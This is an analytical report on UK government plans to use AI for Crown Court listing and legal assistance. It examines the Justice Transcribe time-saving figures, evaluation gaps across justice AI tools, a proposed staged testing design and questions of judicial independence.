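Software could find patterns in past cases, such as charges that often end in a late guilty plea. But a defendant's decision to plead guilty depends heavily on his lawyer's private advice, which the court can't and shouldn't see. An experienced listing officer can't see it either, though she may know that a particular barrister tends to agree pleas outside the courtroom on the first morning of trial.

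A wrong prediction could also affect the outcome of a case. Suppose the tool predicts that a defendant will plead guilty, so the court lists his trial behind another one. He does not plead guilty, the other trial goes ahead, and he waits four more months in prison. He may then plead guilty to get the case over with, and the prediction will look correct in the records. If some groups of defendants have pleaded guilty more often in the past, their trials would be listed behind others more often, even if the software never used their background.

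### Two trials and one courtroom

Better information has a measurable value when a court lists two trials against one courtroom. Here is an invented example. Each trial has a 60 per cent chance of going ahead, and the two are independent, so what happens to one does not affect the other. The chances of an empty room and of a clash are:

neither goes ahead: 0.40 × 0.40 = 16 per cent

both are ready to go ahead: 0.60 × 0.60 = 36 per cent

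In the remaining 48 per cent of cases, exactly one trial is ready and the courtroom is used as intended. Now suppose the 60 per cent was only an average. Half of the court's trials have a 95 per cent chance of going ahead and half have a 25 per cent chance, and a good tool can tell them apart. If the court pairs one of each kind:

neither goes ahead: 0.05 × 0.75 ≈ 4 per cent

both are ready to go ahead: 0.95 × 0.25 ≈ 24 per cent

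Across 100 courtrooms, 96 trials would start instead of 84, and the courts would turn away 24 instead of 36. This is only because the court would stop putting two trials that are likely to be ready in one room and two that are less likely to be ready in another. Each trial would be no more likely to be ready to go ahead than before.

Knowing the chances also lets the court decide whether to double up at all:

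| What the court lists in each of 100 courtrooms | Rooms with no trial | Trials that start | Ready trials turned away |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two trials chosen without better information | 16 | 84 | 36 |
| One 95 per cent trial and one 25 per cent trial | 4 | 96 | 24 |
| One 95 per cent trial alone | 5 | 95 | 0 |

For every 100 courtrooms, adding the weaker trial fills roughly one more and turns away 24 sets of witnesses and lawyers. On these numbers, a court that cares about the human impact of delay should usually give the strong trial a Fixed Date on its own. It could then ring the lawyers in the weaker case to ask why that trial is doubtful. If a guilty plea is likely, the case may need only a short hearing before a judge instead of a week-long trial slot.

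However, some defendants plead guilty only when the trial is about to start. A case that cracks on the day is finished, so leaving weak trials off the list could reduce the number of completed cases, even though more of the listed trials go ahead. The third row of the table doesn't account for this. How much it matters depends on whether an earlier hearing would produce the same pleas.

The assumption that the two trials fail independently is also generous, because a late prison van, a flooded building or a double-booked barrister can stop both. Courtrooms would therefore stand empty more often than calculated. Real predictions would also be less clear-cut than 95 and 25 per cent. If a tool could only sort trials into those with a 65 per cent chance of going ahead and those with a 55 per cent chance, an ideal pair would leave the room empty 15.75 per cent of the time instead of 16, a difference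 the court would hardly notice.

### Grouping similar cases, and blitz courts

The blitz courts planned for London from April 2026 were to start with assaults on emergency workers, of which there were more than 2,000 in the capital last year, according to New Law Journal. Drug possession and commercial burglary were to follow.

The Ministry of Justice expects grouping trials to bring the right people into one place and lead to earlier guilty pleas. If the first trial in a group cracks at ten o'clock, the next may also need the same prosecutor and be short enough to start after lunch. The Bar Council claims that intensive listing combined with more active prosecutors reduces backlogs, so the effect of grouping alone is unclear.

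Software that groups cases needs to know each case's charge, expected length, type of evidence and witness availability. It then proposes a batch for a judge to approve. Staff can do much of this without AI, for example by searching a database for every assault on an emergency worker. A language model might help by reading the case summaries and finding, say, six drugs cases that depend on the same forensic laboratory.

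The most likely mistake is to group cases that share a charge but little else. In one assault on a police officer, a body-worn camera may have recorded the whole incident. In another, the defendant may have been having a psychotic episode, and the court will need expert evidence. The second case would disrupt a batch planned for half-day hearings. Grouping can also mean that one officer is a witness in two trials on the same morning.

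### The pull towards easy cases

Twenty days in one courtroom could hold ten two-day trials, which would cut the backlog by ten cases, or two ten-day trials, which would cut it by two. Managers who are judged on how many cases they complete would prefer the short trials, and software designed to maximise completions would also prioritise them.

Hearing short trials first isn't always unfair. Suppose a two-day trial and a ten-day trial are waiting for the same courtroom. The long trial waits two days if the short one goes first, but the short trial waits ten days if the long one does. Hearing short trials first keeps the average wait down, and people in short cases suffer from delay too. But new short cases keep arriving, so a long trial can stay at the back of the queue indefinitely.

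One remedy is to count the harm of waiting as well as its length. Suppose each day of delay does six times as much harm in the ten-day trial as in the two-day trial, perhaps because a child has to give evidence. Hearing the two-day trial first then causes 2 × 6 = 12 units of harm, while hearing the ten-day trial first causes 10 × 1 = 10, so the ten-day trial should go first. If its delay did only four times as much harm, the totals would be 8 and 10, and the two-day trial should go first.

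Software could apply this rule to thousands of cases, but somebody has to choose the six or the four. Leveson's "objective weighting" would have supplied numbers of this kind. They would make courts more consistent and let people see how a case got its place, but they would also make a moral judgement look precise. The judges used tiers instead, so that judgement is still made in each case, but software has only a rough guide to how much worse one delay is than another.

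The framework lets a Resident Judge set aside part of a court's capacity for Short Trial Courts, which take short cases that have a realistic chance of ending without a full trial. The court may list these cases earlier than their tier would suggest. For example, an assault on a police officer with mostly police evidence would often be in Tier 4, but it could be heard before a Tier 2 rape trial. That may be sensible if the assault case takes an hour and ends in a plea. The framework sets no national limit on the share of capacity a court can use this way.

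The Lady Chief Justice has also suggested using AI to find spare courtrooms, which could have a similar effect. Listing staff can usually move a Tier 3 or Tier 4 trial to another centre in the same region on their own, but moving a Tier 1 or Tier 2 trial requires approval from at least both Resident Judges. If the software finds on Thursday that a courtroom is free the following Monday, a lower-priority trial is easier to move there.

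A further risk is that a tool trained on which cases listing officers chose to hear first would learn their priorities, including the local differences that the framework was meant to reduce. This is less of a concern for a tool that learns how long trials took, because it is mainly learning facts. Cases from before October 2026 also have no record of the tier a judge would have given them. Data from the new framework will take time to build up, because cases already waiting get a tier only at their next hearing, and courts have until July 2027 to publish their plans for applying the framework.

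Even a prediction of whether a trial will go ahead can let past listing decisions influence new ones. Suppose a trial has been postponed twice because the court ran out of time. Software trained on past results may give it a low chance of going ahead if similar trials were often postponed again. A listing officer who relied on that prediction would put the trial behind one more likely to go ahead, and the court might well run out of time again. Under the framework, the extra delay is a reason to give the trial higher priority.

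## What the promised savings of staff time measure

The June announcement gave only one estimate of time saved, 18,750 calendar days a year, and it was for Justice Transcribe, the probation officers' transcription tool. Lammy spoke of "thousands of days of admin work saved for our probation staff" and, in the same sentence, of new tools to cut court backlogs. Dunton reported that the Ministry of Justice's use of AI was on course to save "tens of thousands of staff days a year", under a headline about the ministry's staff in general. A reader could easily have assumed that some of that saving would come from the Crown Court assistants.

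### From a probation meeting to a case note

Probation officers supervise people who are serving community sentences or have been released from prison under conditions. Officers have usually taken notes by hand and typed them up between meetings. Justice Transcribe transcribes the conversation and drafts a summary in the form of a case record. The officer then has to check the draft to make sure the record is reliable.

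The Ministry of Justice piloted the tool during 2025 in Kent, Surrey, Sussex and Wales. In *Probation*, a written answer to Parliament, Richards (2025) called early evaluations "positive" but gave no figures. The ministry rolled the tool out to all probation officers in February and March 2026, according to Scottish Legal News. It now says more than 12,000 officers have access.

### How 450,000 hours became 18,750 days

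The day before Lammy's speech, the ministry published a short data release, the Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026), with usage figures up to 2 June. It included a forecast that the tool would reduce the workload of "sentence management practitioners", the staff who supervise people through their sentences, by around 450,000 hours a year. Dividing by 24 gives the number in the announcement:

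450,000 ÷ 24 = 18,750

The "calendar days" therefore appear to be days of 24 hours. The ministry has not explained the conversion, so this is an inference, but the figures match exactly and it would explain the odd choice of unit. If Probation Service staff work 7.4 hours a day (a 37-hour week), the same total is about 60,800 staff days.

The conversion to days makes the forecast look smaller than it is. Anyone who took the 18,750 days for ordinary working days would arrive at 138,750 hours, less than a third of the 450,000 hours forecast. Spread over 12,000 officers, the forecast saving is 37.5 hours each, or roughly one working week a year. An officer with a heavy caseload would welcome that, though it is only about 43 minutes a week.

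Lammy's remark about days already saved probably has a different basis. By 2 June, officers had used the tool to summarise over 800,000 meetings, and the ministry estimated that this had saved 133,333 hours. That is about 5,600 days of 24 hours or 18,000 working days, and both are consistent with "thousands of days".

### Whether officers use it enough

In its estimates, the ministry assumes that the tool saves about 10 minutes per meeting. If the forecast uses the same assumption, reaching it would take 2.7 million meetings a year. The ministry has published four counts of meetings since 7 October 2025. The table's last column converts the growth between counts into a yearly rate.

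| Date of count | Meetings summarised so far | Hours saved, at 10 minutes each | Yearly rate since the previous count |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 February 2026 | over 150,000 | 25,000 | 0.4 million |
| 2 June | over 800,000 | 133,000 | 2.2 million |
| 29 July | over 1.2 million | 200,000 | 2.6 million |
| 14 September | over 1.5 million | 250,000 | 2.3 million |

From June to mid-September, officers summarised meetings at a rate of about 2.5 million a year, or 91 per cent of the rate needed to meet the forecast. The apparent dip after July may only reflect summer holidays or rounding. If each total reported as "over" a given number is up to 100,000 meetings too low, the rate since June could be between 2.1 and 2.8 million a year.

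The comparison makes the forecast look slightly more accurate than it is, because the forecast covers only sentence management staff, while the counts include everyone who uses the tool. Even so, within months of the rollout, use has come close to the level the ministry needed, which is unusual for a new government computer system. Any serious doubt about the 450,000 hours is therefore about the 10-minute figure.

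### Ten minutes per meeting

The Ministry of Justice counts meetings from the software's usage records. The 10-minute figure came from Probation Workforce Transformation, a team in HM Prison and Probation Service, which called it "a broad operational assumption". In its first data release, in February, the ministry warned that the resulting total was "an illustrative estimate only" and did not account for differences in meeting length, meeting type, how staff use the tool or the quality of the summaries. In June, it described the 450,000 hours as a modelled estimate, "not a measure of observed time saved".

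People who repeat the numbers have tended to leave out these warnings. The Justice AI Unit's *Building a faster, fairer, and more accessible system with AI* quotes Lammy as saying that the trials had saved 25,000 hours. According to Solicitor News' *Justice transcribes data records over 1 million probation meetings, summarised*, the ministry later told Parliament that the tool had saved around 130,000 hours, and then put the total at more than 160,000 after a million uses. All three totals match the number of meetings multiplied by 10 minutes. The claimed saving will therefore rise as more officers use the tool, even if nobody measures how long their work takes.

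The ministry also doesn't say whether the 10-minute saving allows for checking and correcting the summary. Suppose an officer used to spend 20 minutes writing up a meeting and now spends 10, including a quick read of the draft. If a careful check would take five minutes longer, the saving falls to five minutes and the yearly total to 225,000 hours. If it would take 10 minutes longer, there is no saving. The officers with the least time may also be the least likely to check properly, and skipping the check would make the saving look bigger.

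In *Artificial Intelligence in Probation*, a paper for the probation inspectorate, McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2026) warned against assuming that automation always reduces paperwork, since checking the output can add to it. They also questioned whether taking fewer notes necessarily improves officers' relationships with people on probation, because taking notes by hand may be part of how some officers engage with them.

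### The 75 per cent claim

The Justice AI Unit's *Speech AI* reports a 75 per cent reduction in note-taking time in the pilots. It does not give the number of officers, the length of their notes before the pilot or the method of measurement. The archived government page *Reducing administrative burden for justice professionals with AI transcription* adds only that the figure came from "early pilot testing". McClory-Tiarks and colleagues, citing the ministry and its AI unit, put the reduction at 50 per cent for the period up to June 2026.

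A saving of 10 minutes per meeting could be a 50 per cent cut if the notes used to take 20 minutes, or a 75 per cent cut if they took a little over 13. The ministry has not published the original time, so nobody outside it can check whether the claims agree. The lower percentage may reflect a wider group of users, since volunteers in a pilot are often keener than the colleagues who get the tool later.

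Officers' accounts are very favourable. One told the Justice AI Unit about a day with 10 appointments, after which "I walked out at 8pm with everything logged", which the officer said had never happened before. At 10 minutes per appointment, the tool would have saved an hour and 40 minutes that day, and the officer reported starting the next day on other work instead of catching up. In the app, users gave the tool an average of 4.7 stars out of 5 in over 63,000 reviews, or about one review for every 13 meetings. The ministry cautions that the reviews are voluntary and may not represent all users. Given how much officers like the tool, it probably saves them some time, but star ratings can't be used to work out whether it saves 10 minutes or three.

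### What the National Audit Office added

In October 2026 the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending for Parliament, published a case study of Justice Transcribe. Scottish Legal News reported the NAO's estimate that the tool "could save" 450,000 staff hours a year. The ministry had forecast the same figure in June, so the NAO very probably repeated it rather than measuring the saving independently. Scottish Legal News went further in its headline, claiming that the tool "saves probation officers time".

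The National Audit Office (NAO) reported that staff described spending less time on notes, keeping better records and engaging more effectively with the people they supervise. It offered its case study, *Productivity improvement*, as "a practical example for civil servants", with five steps from spotting an opportunity to making the change routine. Its lessons include involving frontline staff and testing before a wider rollout. The NAO's interest in how the ministry introduced the tool is a good sign for the management of the project, and the lessons would be useful to anyone planning the Crown Court assistants. But the case study shouldn't count as a second source for the 450,000 hours.

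In August the Ministry of Justice said its new data release included the forecast, but it contained only the meeting counts and the 10-minute calculation. The June forecast therefore appears to be the latest one.

### Errors in the record

The ministry has not included an error rate for Justice Transcribe in any of its data releases. By September, Justice Transcribe had summarised 1.5 million meetings, but the ministry had not finished the tool's transparency record, a standard form on which government departments explain how an algorithmic tool works.

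Speech recognition software can get a word wrong, and a summary of the transcript can then include the mistake. For example, a man on probation might say, "I've not been round to hers since March." If the software drops the "not", the record could suggest that he has been visiting a woman he is banned from contacting. An officer who was in the room will probably notice the error if she reads the note that afternoon, but a colleague who takes over the case six months later will have no memory of the conversation to check it against.

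The reported problems come mostly from social work, where councils use similar commercial products. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, studied these tools and found that they did save time. But Parker (2026), writing about the findings in *Scribe and prejudice*, warned that the consequences could be serious if social workers do not review the output properly. According to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*, the institute considered existing evaluations "limited and light-touch" and found that nobody was fully assessing risks such as bias and hallucination.

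In September the law reform charity JUSTICE raised similar concerns about family courts, which rely on social workers' records. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”*, reported the charity's warnings that some tools fill in gaps where the audio is poor and that some delete the recording within 30 days. If a tool does both, then once the recording is gone nobody can establish whether a disputed sentence was spoken. These findings can't be assumed to apply to Justice Transcribe, which is a different product, but they show why any estimate of the time a transcription tool saves should account for the time spent correcting its output.

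Sometimes saving time for one group of staff creates work for another. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues describe a trial in which Hertfordshire police used language models to write witness statements. It reduced the work of the officers taking the statements, but disclosure officers and the CPS then had to disclose every version the software produced. Counting only the time saved by the officers taking the statements would have made the trial look like a success.

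### Why the figure does not carry over to the Crown Court

Justice Transcribe does one fairly uniform task millions of times a year, for staff who were present at the conversation and can often correct the summary from memory. A barrister who asks an assistant to analyse a thousand pages of evidence was not there when the witnesses gave their statements, and has to check the answer against the papers.

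To save 450,000 hours a year, the legal assistants would have to save an average of nearly four hours on each of the 114,490 cases that the Crown Court completed in 2025. The average case needs only 3.3 hours of hearings, though preparation can take far longer. The saving could be large in a fraud trial with many documents and close to nothing in a burglary case where the defendant pleads guilty at the first opportunity. Whether any saved hours would lead to more completed trials depends on what the court is short of.

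The tool that immigration and asylum judges were testing in June is closer to court work. The ministry has since rolled it out nationally across the Immigration and Asylum Chamber as Judicial Transcribe. It turns evidence, arguments and spoken decisions into structured notes, so that judges can listen instead of writing. Solicitor News reported that HMCTS finished early testing at the start of 2025 and found "strong accuracy". The Justice AI Unit's *Justice Transcribe in Courts* lists faster preparation of decisions among the early results. Neither source gives a number, so the national rollout shows that the ministry was satisfied but not how many hours an immigration judge saves.

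An official transcript of a Crown Court trial has to be much more accurate than a tribunal judge's notes, because lawyers may use the transcript in an appeal, while the judge heard the evidence and can work from notes with some errors. In a ministerial answer to Parliament, *Law Reporting*, Freer (2024) put the required accuracy at 99.5 per cent. If that means 99.5 per cent of words, and people speak at about 150 words a minute, the transcript of a sitting day with 3.3 hours of hearings could have about 150 wrong words and still meet the standard. In April 2026 the Ministry of Justice announced a study of whether Justice Transcribe could meet the required standard while making transcripts faster and cheaper to produce than they are now, when outside contractors produce them.

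Ministers have not promised that transcribing hearings across the courts will save staff time. Sackman (2026), in *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*, told Parliament in March that the ministry had published no estimate of any saving, and that the main purpose was to make justice more open. A cheaper transcript would be worthwhile for a victim who wants to read what the judge said, even if it saved court staff no time.

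Probation officers are also testing a version in the courts, in interviews for pre-sentence reports, which help a judge decide on a sentence. The software drafts notes, which the officer corrects and uses as one of several sources for the report. The ministry plans to assess whether this saves time and improves the reports. The pilot could measure the time saved in one part of a criminal case, after the defendant has pleaded guilty or been convicted, but not the time a lawyer saves in preparing for trial.

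## How the tools would be tested before use in court

In June the Ministry of Justice promised to test the AI legal assistants in "highly controlled environments" before anyone used them in the Crown Court. The trials would set "clear standards for safe and ethical use". The software would have to meet "the high bar required by judges and lawyers" before the ministry considered a rollout.

The ministry did not say where the trials would take place, how long they would last, what result would count as a pass, who would judge it or whether the results would be public. A highly controlled environment could be a secure computer holding copies of old cases, or one courtroom with live cases and a supervisor, and the two would produce very different evidence. The ministry also gave no figure for the "high bar", so somebody would have to decide how many mistakes are too many, and whether to compare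 the software with perfection or with a barrister reading the same papers under normal working pressure.

The ministry does not appear to have announced a supplier, test site or start date since then. Hilborne's list of AI uses from the government's October response to Leveson does not include a legal research assistant, and neither do the examples in Rose's report of Sackman's September speech. The ministry may still be choosing its partners.

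The best guide to how the tools might be tested is a written answer from March about the listing pilots. Sackman told Parliament that HMCTS would look at administrative effort, the speed, consistency and accuracy of listing, the use of court capacity, and feedback from staff and judges. These criteria are reasonable for a scheduling tool, but none of them covers the effect on people whose trials are rescheduled.

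The timing of the evaluation is more worrying. The pilot's findings would inform the decision on wider use, but Sackman promised an evaluation to the government's own research standards only "if we proceed". She would expect to publish that evaluation. If the ministry treated the legal assistants in the same way, the public would see the fullest evidence after the decision. If the ministry dropped the assistants, the public might see nothing, even though a chambers considering a similar product would want to know why the assistants had failed.

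### The AI Growth Lab

The trials are very probably separate from the new AI Growth Lab, though a reader of the June press release could easily have assumed that they would take place there. The government launched the lab on 8 June, the day before Lammy's speech, and the ministry described it as a "secure, controlled setting" for developing AI products. The ministry presented the lab as a way to help legal technology companies bring products to market, and did not connect it with the Crown Court. In her September speech, Sackman also treated the lab and the ministry's own AI tools as different tasks.

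The lab also does less testing than its name suggests. It is an advisory sandbox, in which regulators help companies work out how existing rules apply to a new product. The government's launch notice, *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*, lists four participating bodies: the Legal Services Board, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), the Council for Licensed Conveyancers and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. The Legal Services Board oversees the Bar Standards Board, but the Bar Standards Board is not itself listed. Because it regulates barristers, its absence would be strange in a scheme for testing software for Crown Court barristers.

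Any type of organisation could apply if it was established in the UK or had a branch there, according to *AI Growth Lab*, the entry on the government's grants website. The SRA encouraged public sector organisations to apply, so HMCTS could in principle have put forward its own tool. Applications closed on 27 September. The government planned to choose about a dozen projects, start work with them on 2 November and close the scheme on 30 July 2027. Participants get no funding.

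Legal Futures' *Legal Services AI Growth Lab opens doors for applications* quotes the ministry as saying that the lab "cannot change legislation or create exemptions from the law". A company might ask, for example, whether it can use clients' data to improve its software, or whether sending a document to an AI supplier endangers legal privilege, the right to keep communications with a lawyer confidential. Anyone building an assistant for criminal cases would need answers to both.

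After about nine months, the lab gives the supplier advice but does not certify or approve its product. Taking part also offers no protection if a regulator later finds that the product broke the rules. The supplier might therefore understand its legal duties better, but the court would still not know how often the software missed an alibi.

The government may give later labs more power. Tech Jack Solutions' *UK Launches Advisory AI Growth Lab With Legal Services Pilot* reports that Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, said legislation for statutory sandboxes would follow in autumn 2026. Such powers might allow regulators to suspend some rules while a tool is being tested, but they would not provide a way to measure its accuracy.

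### Forty-five tools and seven public evaluations

Other AI projects in the justice system give some reason to doubt that the tools will be thoroughly evaluated in public unless someone insists on it. The Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds research, commissioned the Cambridge academic Holli Sargeant to review the evidence. For *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), she searched government publications, academic work and suppliers' documents for AI tools in or close to the UK justice system. She counted tools that were in use, being trialled or publicly announced, and left out informal use, such as a barrister asking ChatGPT a question.

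She found 45 tools, of which 27 were live, 12 were pilots and six were still exploratory. The review focused on administrative, civil and family justice and did not set out to cover crime, though three of the tools were for criminal cases. The largest group, 12 tools, was in courts and tribunals, and all 12 were for staff, judges or other professionals rather than the public.

Only seven of the 45 tools had a public evaluation. One more was being evaluated, and Sargeant found no evaluation of the other 37. Even among the 27 tools that were live rather than still on trial, 22 had no public evaluation. Government bodies carried out three of the seven evaluations, all of government tools. Three more were academic, and a supplier commissioned the other.

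Some of the missing evaluations probably exist. Sargeant cautions that departments and suppliers may have done internal assessments that they never published. She adds that the justice system has less of a tradition of independent evaluation than other public services, and that most of the tools whose underlying model is known run on commercial models that outsiders can't inspect. Many suppliers and departments published claims about time saved or satisfied users without publishing the methods behind them. The ministry did warn that its figure of 10 minutes saved per probation meeting was an assumption.

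Existing research is mostly about efficiency. Sargeant found 48 relevant UK studies and rated nine as strong evidence. Of the 48, 31 were mainly about how well or how quickly the system worked, and 26 did not cover the effects on individuals or groups. None followed a person whose case had been sorted, advised on or decided with the help of AI. No evaluation of a tool in use in the UK had tested whether human oversight works in practice. This gap is a concern for the Crown Court plan because a lawyer's check is the main protection against a false citation or a misleading summary.

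Sargeant also concluded that even limited use of AI to assist tribunals may make the process seem less fair and less dignified to the public. Even an accurate AI summary could therefore damage confidence in a hearing. She treats this kind of research as an early sign of how people may react, not as a substitute for asking people whose own cases involved AI. Defendants facing prison might well react more strongly than people in a tribunal, or they might care much more about getting a trial date, and the tribunal evidence does not show which.

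One of the better-designed trials shows why publication matters. Citizens Advice, which gives free advice to the public, tested an assistant called Caddy that drafts answers for its advisers. To make the comparison fair, the developers randomly sent each adviser's question to Caddy or to a human supervisor. But Sargeant found only a blog post with selected results, which did not give the number of questions or the method of analysis. By then, Caddy was in six local offices and a national expansion was planned. Publishing a trial plan before the results makes it harder to choose a flattering measure afterwards. The researchers testing Housing Helper, a chatbot for people with housing problems, published theirs in December 2025 and expect results in spring 2027.

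Sargeant says that in her review she is arguing for using AI transparently and measuring what matters, and that the review is "not an argument against AI in justice" (St John's College, Cambridge, *AI rollout in UK justice system is outpacing scrutiny, new report warns*).

### The warning from the Common Platform

Lawyers' organisations asked for much the same when Lammy announced the assistants. According to Legal Futures, Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society, said that the pilot "must be thoroughly evaluated" and that its results and the effect of AI on the justice system should be made public.

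The Criminal Bar Association, which represents criminal barristers, was more worried about money. Its vice chair, Andrew Thomas KC, welcomed the plan but told the Law Gazette that enthusiasm for AI must not lead to "blowing the precious MoJ budget on technology". He said the government had wasted hundreds of millions of pounds on computer systems that failed to live up to their promise, citing the recent "major problems" with the rollout of the Common Platform, the online system for criminal cases. In 2023 the National Audit Office reported that problems with the Common Platform had put extra pressure on the criminal courts.

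The history of the Common Platform is a guide to what happens when busy courts start using a large new system. It doesn't show how accurate an AI assistant would be, because the Common Platform is not a language model. An assistant that did well on tidy test files could still fail in use because the latest witness statement is in another system or a barrister can't log in from the cells, and testing the model alone would not reveal either problem.

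Thomas also wanted judges, lawyers and investigators to learn the limits of AI before they used it. A trial of the software should therefore test the training too. If the only participants are enthusiasts with a full day's instruction, their results will be weak evidence of how a barrister would use the software after receiving a login and a two-page guide.

Lammy argued that the tools should be tested first because safeguards matter in criminal justice, and he described the ministry as an "incubation, testing, experimenting place" for them. If the assistants do save time, defendants and victims would wait longer than necessary during a year of testing. But a small pilot can start while developers are still improving the software, and a staged introduction would let some courts benefit while others serve as the comparison. Abandoning a bad tool would also be much cheaper in two courts than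 in all of them.

### A test in three stages

The ministry could answer most of the open questions in three stages. It would first test the assistant on finished cases, then run it alongside live cases without letting it affect them, and finally compare courts that use it with courts that do not.

The testers could choose 300 finished Crown Court cases at random. Experienced criminal barristers would read each file without time pressure and write down what a good analysis should contain, including conflicts between witnesses, missing evidence and the relevant law. The assistant would then analyse the file as it stood a month before the trial. Other barristers would analyse the same file without the assistant, in the time they would normally have. Markers would compare the results without knowing who or what produced them.

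If the assistant reports a conflict that isn't on the barristers' list, the markers should go back to the papers before counting it as a false alarm, because the barristers may have missed it. The testers should also avoid cases with well-known published judgments, since a language model may have learned the outcome during training.

The tests would also need realistic questions. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice “not being measured”* (Jones, 2026) describes an analysis of more than 3,800 questions that members of the public put to a legal tool based on GPT-4. About 70 per cent gave no facts about the person's situation. Barristers would give more detail, but one with ten minutes before a hearing may also type only a few words. A test using only carefully written questions would make the software look better than it is.

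The ministry should publish the pass mark before testing starts, because if it chose the mark after seeing the results, it could set one that almost any tool would pass. The mark might require, for instance, that the assistant makes serious errors no more often than barristers working by hand, and that it saves them at least a fifth of their time even after they have checked its work. Those thresholds are open to argument.

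In the next stage, the assistant would analyse live cases while the lawyers worked as usual and never saw its output. Engineers call this running in shadow mode. It would show how well the software handles late evidence, bad scans and files that change every week. Afterwards, the testers would compare its analysis with what the lawyers found themselves.

Testing raises an ethical difficulty if the assistant finds evidence that the defence has overlooked, such as a message in which the victim threatened the defendant. The testers couldn't withhold the message to protect the experiment, so an independent lawyer would have to review urgent findings and have the power to pass them on. The testers should then record the case separately, because the assistant has affected it.

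Nobody uses the assistant in shadow mode, so testers can't find out how much time it saves or whether people trust it too readily. Before the final stage, some lawyers would have to work with it under supervision. The testers could plant a few errors in its output, count how many the lawyers catch, and correct the rest before they do harm.

**A comparison between courts.** The ministry could draw lots to decide which court centres get the assistant first and which get it six months later. Otherwise, enthusiastic or well-run courts would volunteer, and their results might have improved without the assistant. All the courts would be adjusting to the National Listing Framework and the new case co-ordinators at the same time, so those changes should affect both groups about equally. Barristers work at more than one court and would carry their new habits with them, which would make the assistant's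 effect a little harder to measure.

Even this comparison could easily miss an effect on ineffective trials. About 25 per cent of trials are ineffective, and in 2024 unready lawyers accounted for roughly 18 per cent of those. If the assistants prevented every ineffective trial due to unready lawyers, the rate would fall to about 20.6 per cent. The ministry would need around 1,400 trials in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall of that size. If the assistants prevented only a third of these ineffective trials, which is still optimistic, it would need about 13,000 in each group. The two groups together would equal roughly ten months of all trials listed in the Crown Court. In practice the ministry would need even more, because trials at the same court tend to go wrong for the same reasons.

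A short pilot that found no change in ineffective trials would prove very little. The testers would learn more by measuring how long lawyers spend on each case and how many mistakes they make, because every case provides data on both.

### Why 300 clean cases are not enough

Suppose the assistant gets through all 300 past cases without a serious error, such as inventing a confession or missing an alibi. It would be tempting to call the software safe. But if it really made a serious error in 1 per cent of cases, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be:

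0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5 per cent

If the assistant makes no serious mistakes in 300 test cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of test cases (3 ÷ 300 = 1 per cent). If lawyers used the assistant in every case that the Crown Court completes, a 1 per cent error rate would mean that someone had to catch a serious mistake in about 1,145 cases a year, based on the number completed in 2025.

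To bring the limit down to one case in a thousand, the testers would need about 3,000 clean cases. These figures also assume that the markers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the true rate could still be about 2 per cent after 300 apparently clean cases.

The result is less damning than it may look, because a barrister with 300 good cases would be open to the same doubt and would still be allowed to take another. But her mistakes affect her own clients, while a fault in a shared assistant could affect every court that uses it on the same day, which is a good reason to keep recording errors after a rollout.

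Testers can learn about rare errors faster by choosing difficult files, such as those with three people called Mohammed Khan or a witness who changes her story. The error rate on those files will be higher than in ordinary work, so testers should report it separately.

The supplier may also replace the underlying model after testing, and the results would then be for a version no longer in use. The ministry could keep some of the past cases secret and test each new version on them before courts use it.

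### What to measure

No single number would be enough to decide on a rollout.

| What to measure | How to measure it | How the result could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Serious errors and omissions per case, marked against the papers | Markers may overlook the same detail as the software |
| Checking time | Minutes from opening the file to a usable answer, including work done again | People may check more carefully when they know someone is timing them |
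| Ineffective trials | Share of trials that fail because one side was not ready | A short trial may be too small to show a change |
| Fairness | Access to the tool on each side, and how defendants, victims and witnesses rate the process | People who like the verdict may rate the process more highly |
| Effects on different groups | All of the above, reported separately for each group | Small groups produce unreliable figures |

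A tool's overall score can hide worse performance for some groups of people. Sargeant describes a 2021 study by Mistica and colleagues of an Australian tool that sorts requests for free legal help by area of law. They scored it from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines the share of relevant requests it found with the share of its choices that were correct. The tool scored 0.671 overall but 0.540 for older people. The gap was wider in family law, one of its strongest subjects, where it scored 0.793 overall and 0.545 for older people. Sargeant found no UK study that broke down a tool's performance in this way.

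The Australian figures can't be used to predict how an assistant would perform in the Crown Court, where the groups at risk may be different. Defendants who speak through an interpreter are one example, because the software may be working from a translation of what they said. Teenagers are another if their messages are full of slang that older people and older software would misunderstand.

If 5 per cent of cases involved an interpreter, a random sample of 300 test cases would contain only about 15 of them. A tool could make no serious errors in those 15 and still have a serious error rate of about 18 per cent in such cases. The testers would have to add more cases with interpreters and report those results separately from the average.

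## Who decides, and who answers for mistakes

The Ministry of Justice can pay for an AI tool and HMCTS can install it, but neither can tell judges how to use the tool's output when running trials or listing cases. The Lady Chief Justice is responsible by law for judges' training, guidance and deployment and for allocating work within the courts, as the Judiciary of England and Wales pointed out in its response to Leveson.

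The Lord Chancellor swears an oath to defend the independence of the judges and to provide the resources the courts need. The current Lord Chancellor, Alex Norris, is also Justice Secretary, so he has to protect judges from political pressure while running the department that wants cases to move faster.

Judges have their own policies on AI, while HMCTS has a set of principles for the systems it develops and maintains, according to *Courts*, a ministerial answer to Parliament (Levitt, 2025).

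### Why a government tool raises a question of independence

The state is a party to almost every Crown Court case, because the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) brings most prosecutions. The CPS answers to the Attorney General rather than the Justice Secretary, but both ministers belong to the same government. A defendant might reasonably ask why the state that is prosecuting him also supplies software that summarises the evidence for his judge.

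An AI summary affects which facts the judge notices first. This makes it different from the courtroom, computer and clerk that the ministry already provides, which few people think influence verdicts. In the speech *Without Fear or Favour*, Sharp (2026), the senior judge in the Ayinde case, argued that an AI model bought by the government "may, without impropriety, reflect executive priorities". Someone has to choose the model's data, its sources and what counts as a good answer. If the ministry judged a tool mainly by how many cases courts completed, the developers might tune it to label more cases as simple, even if no minister interfered in any case.

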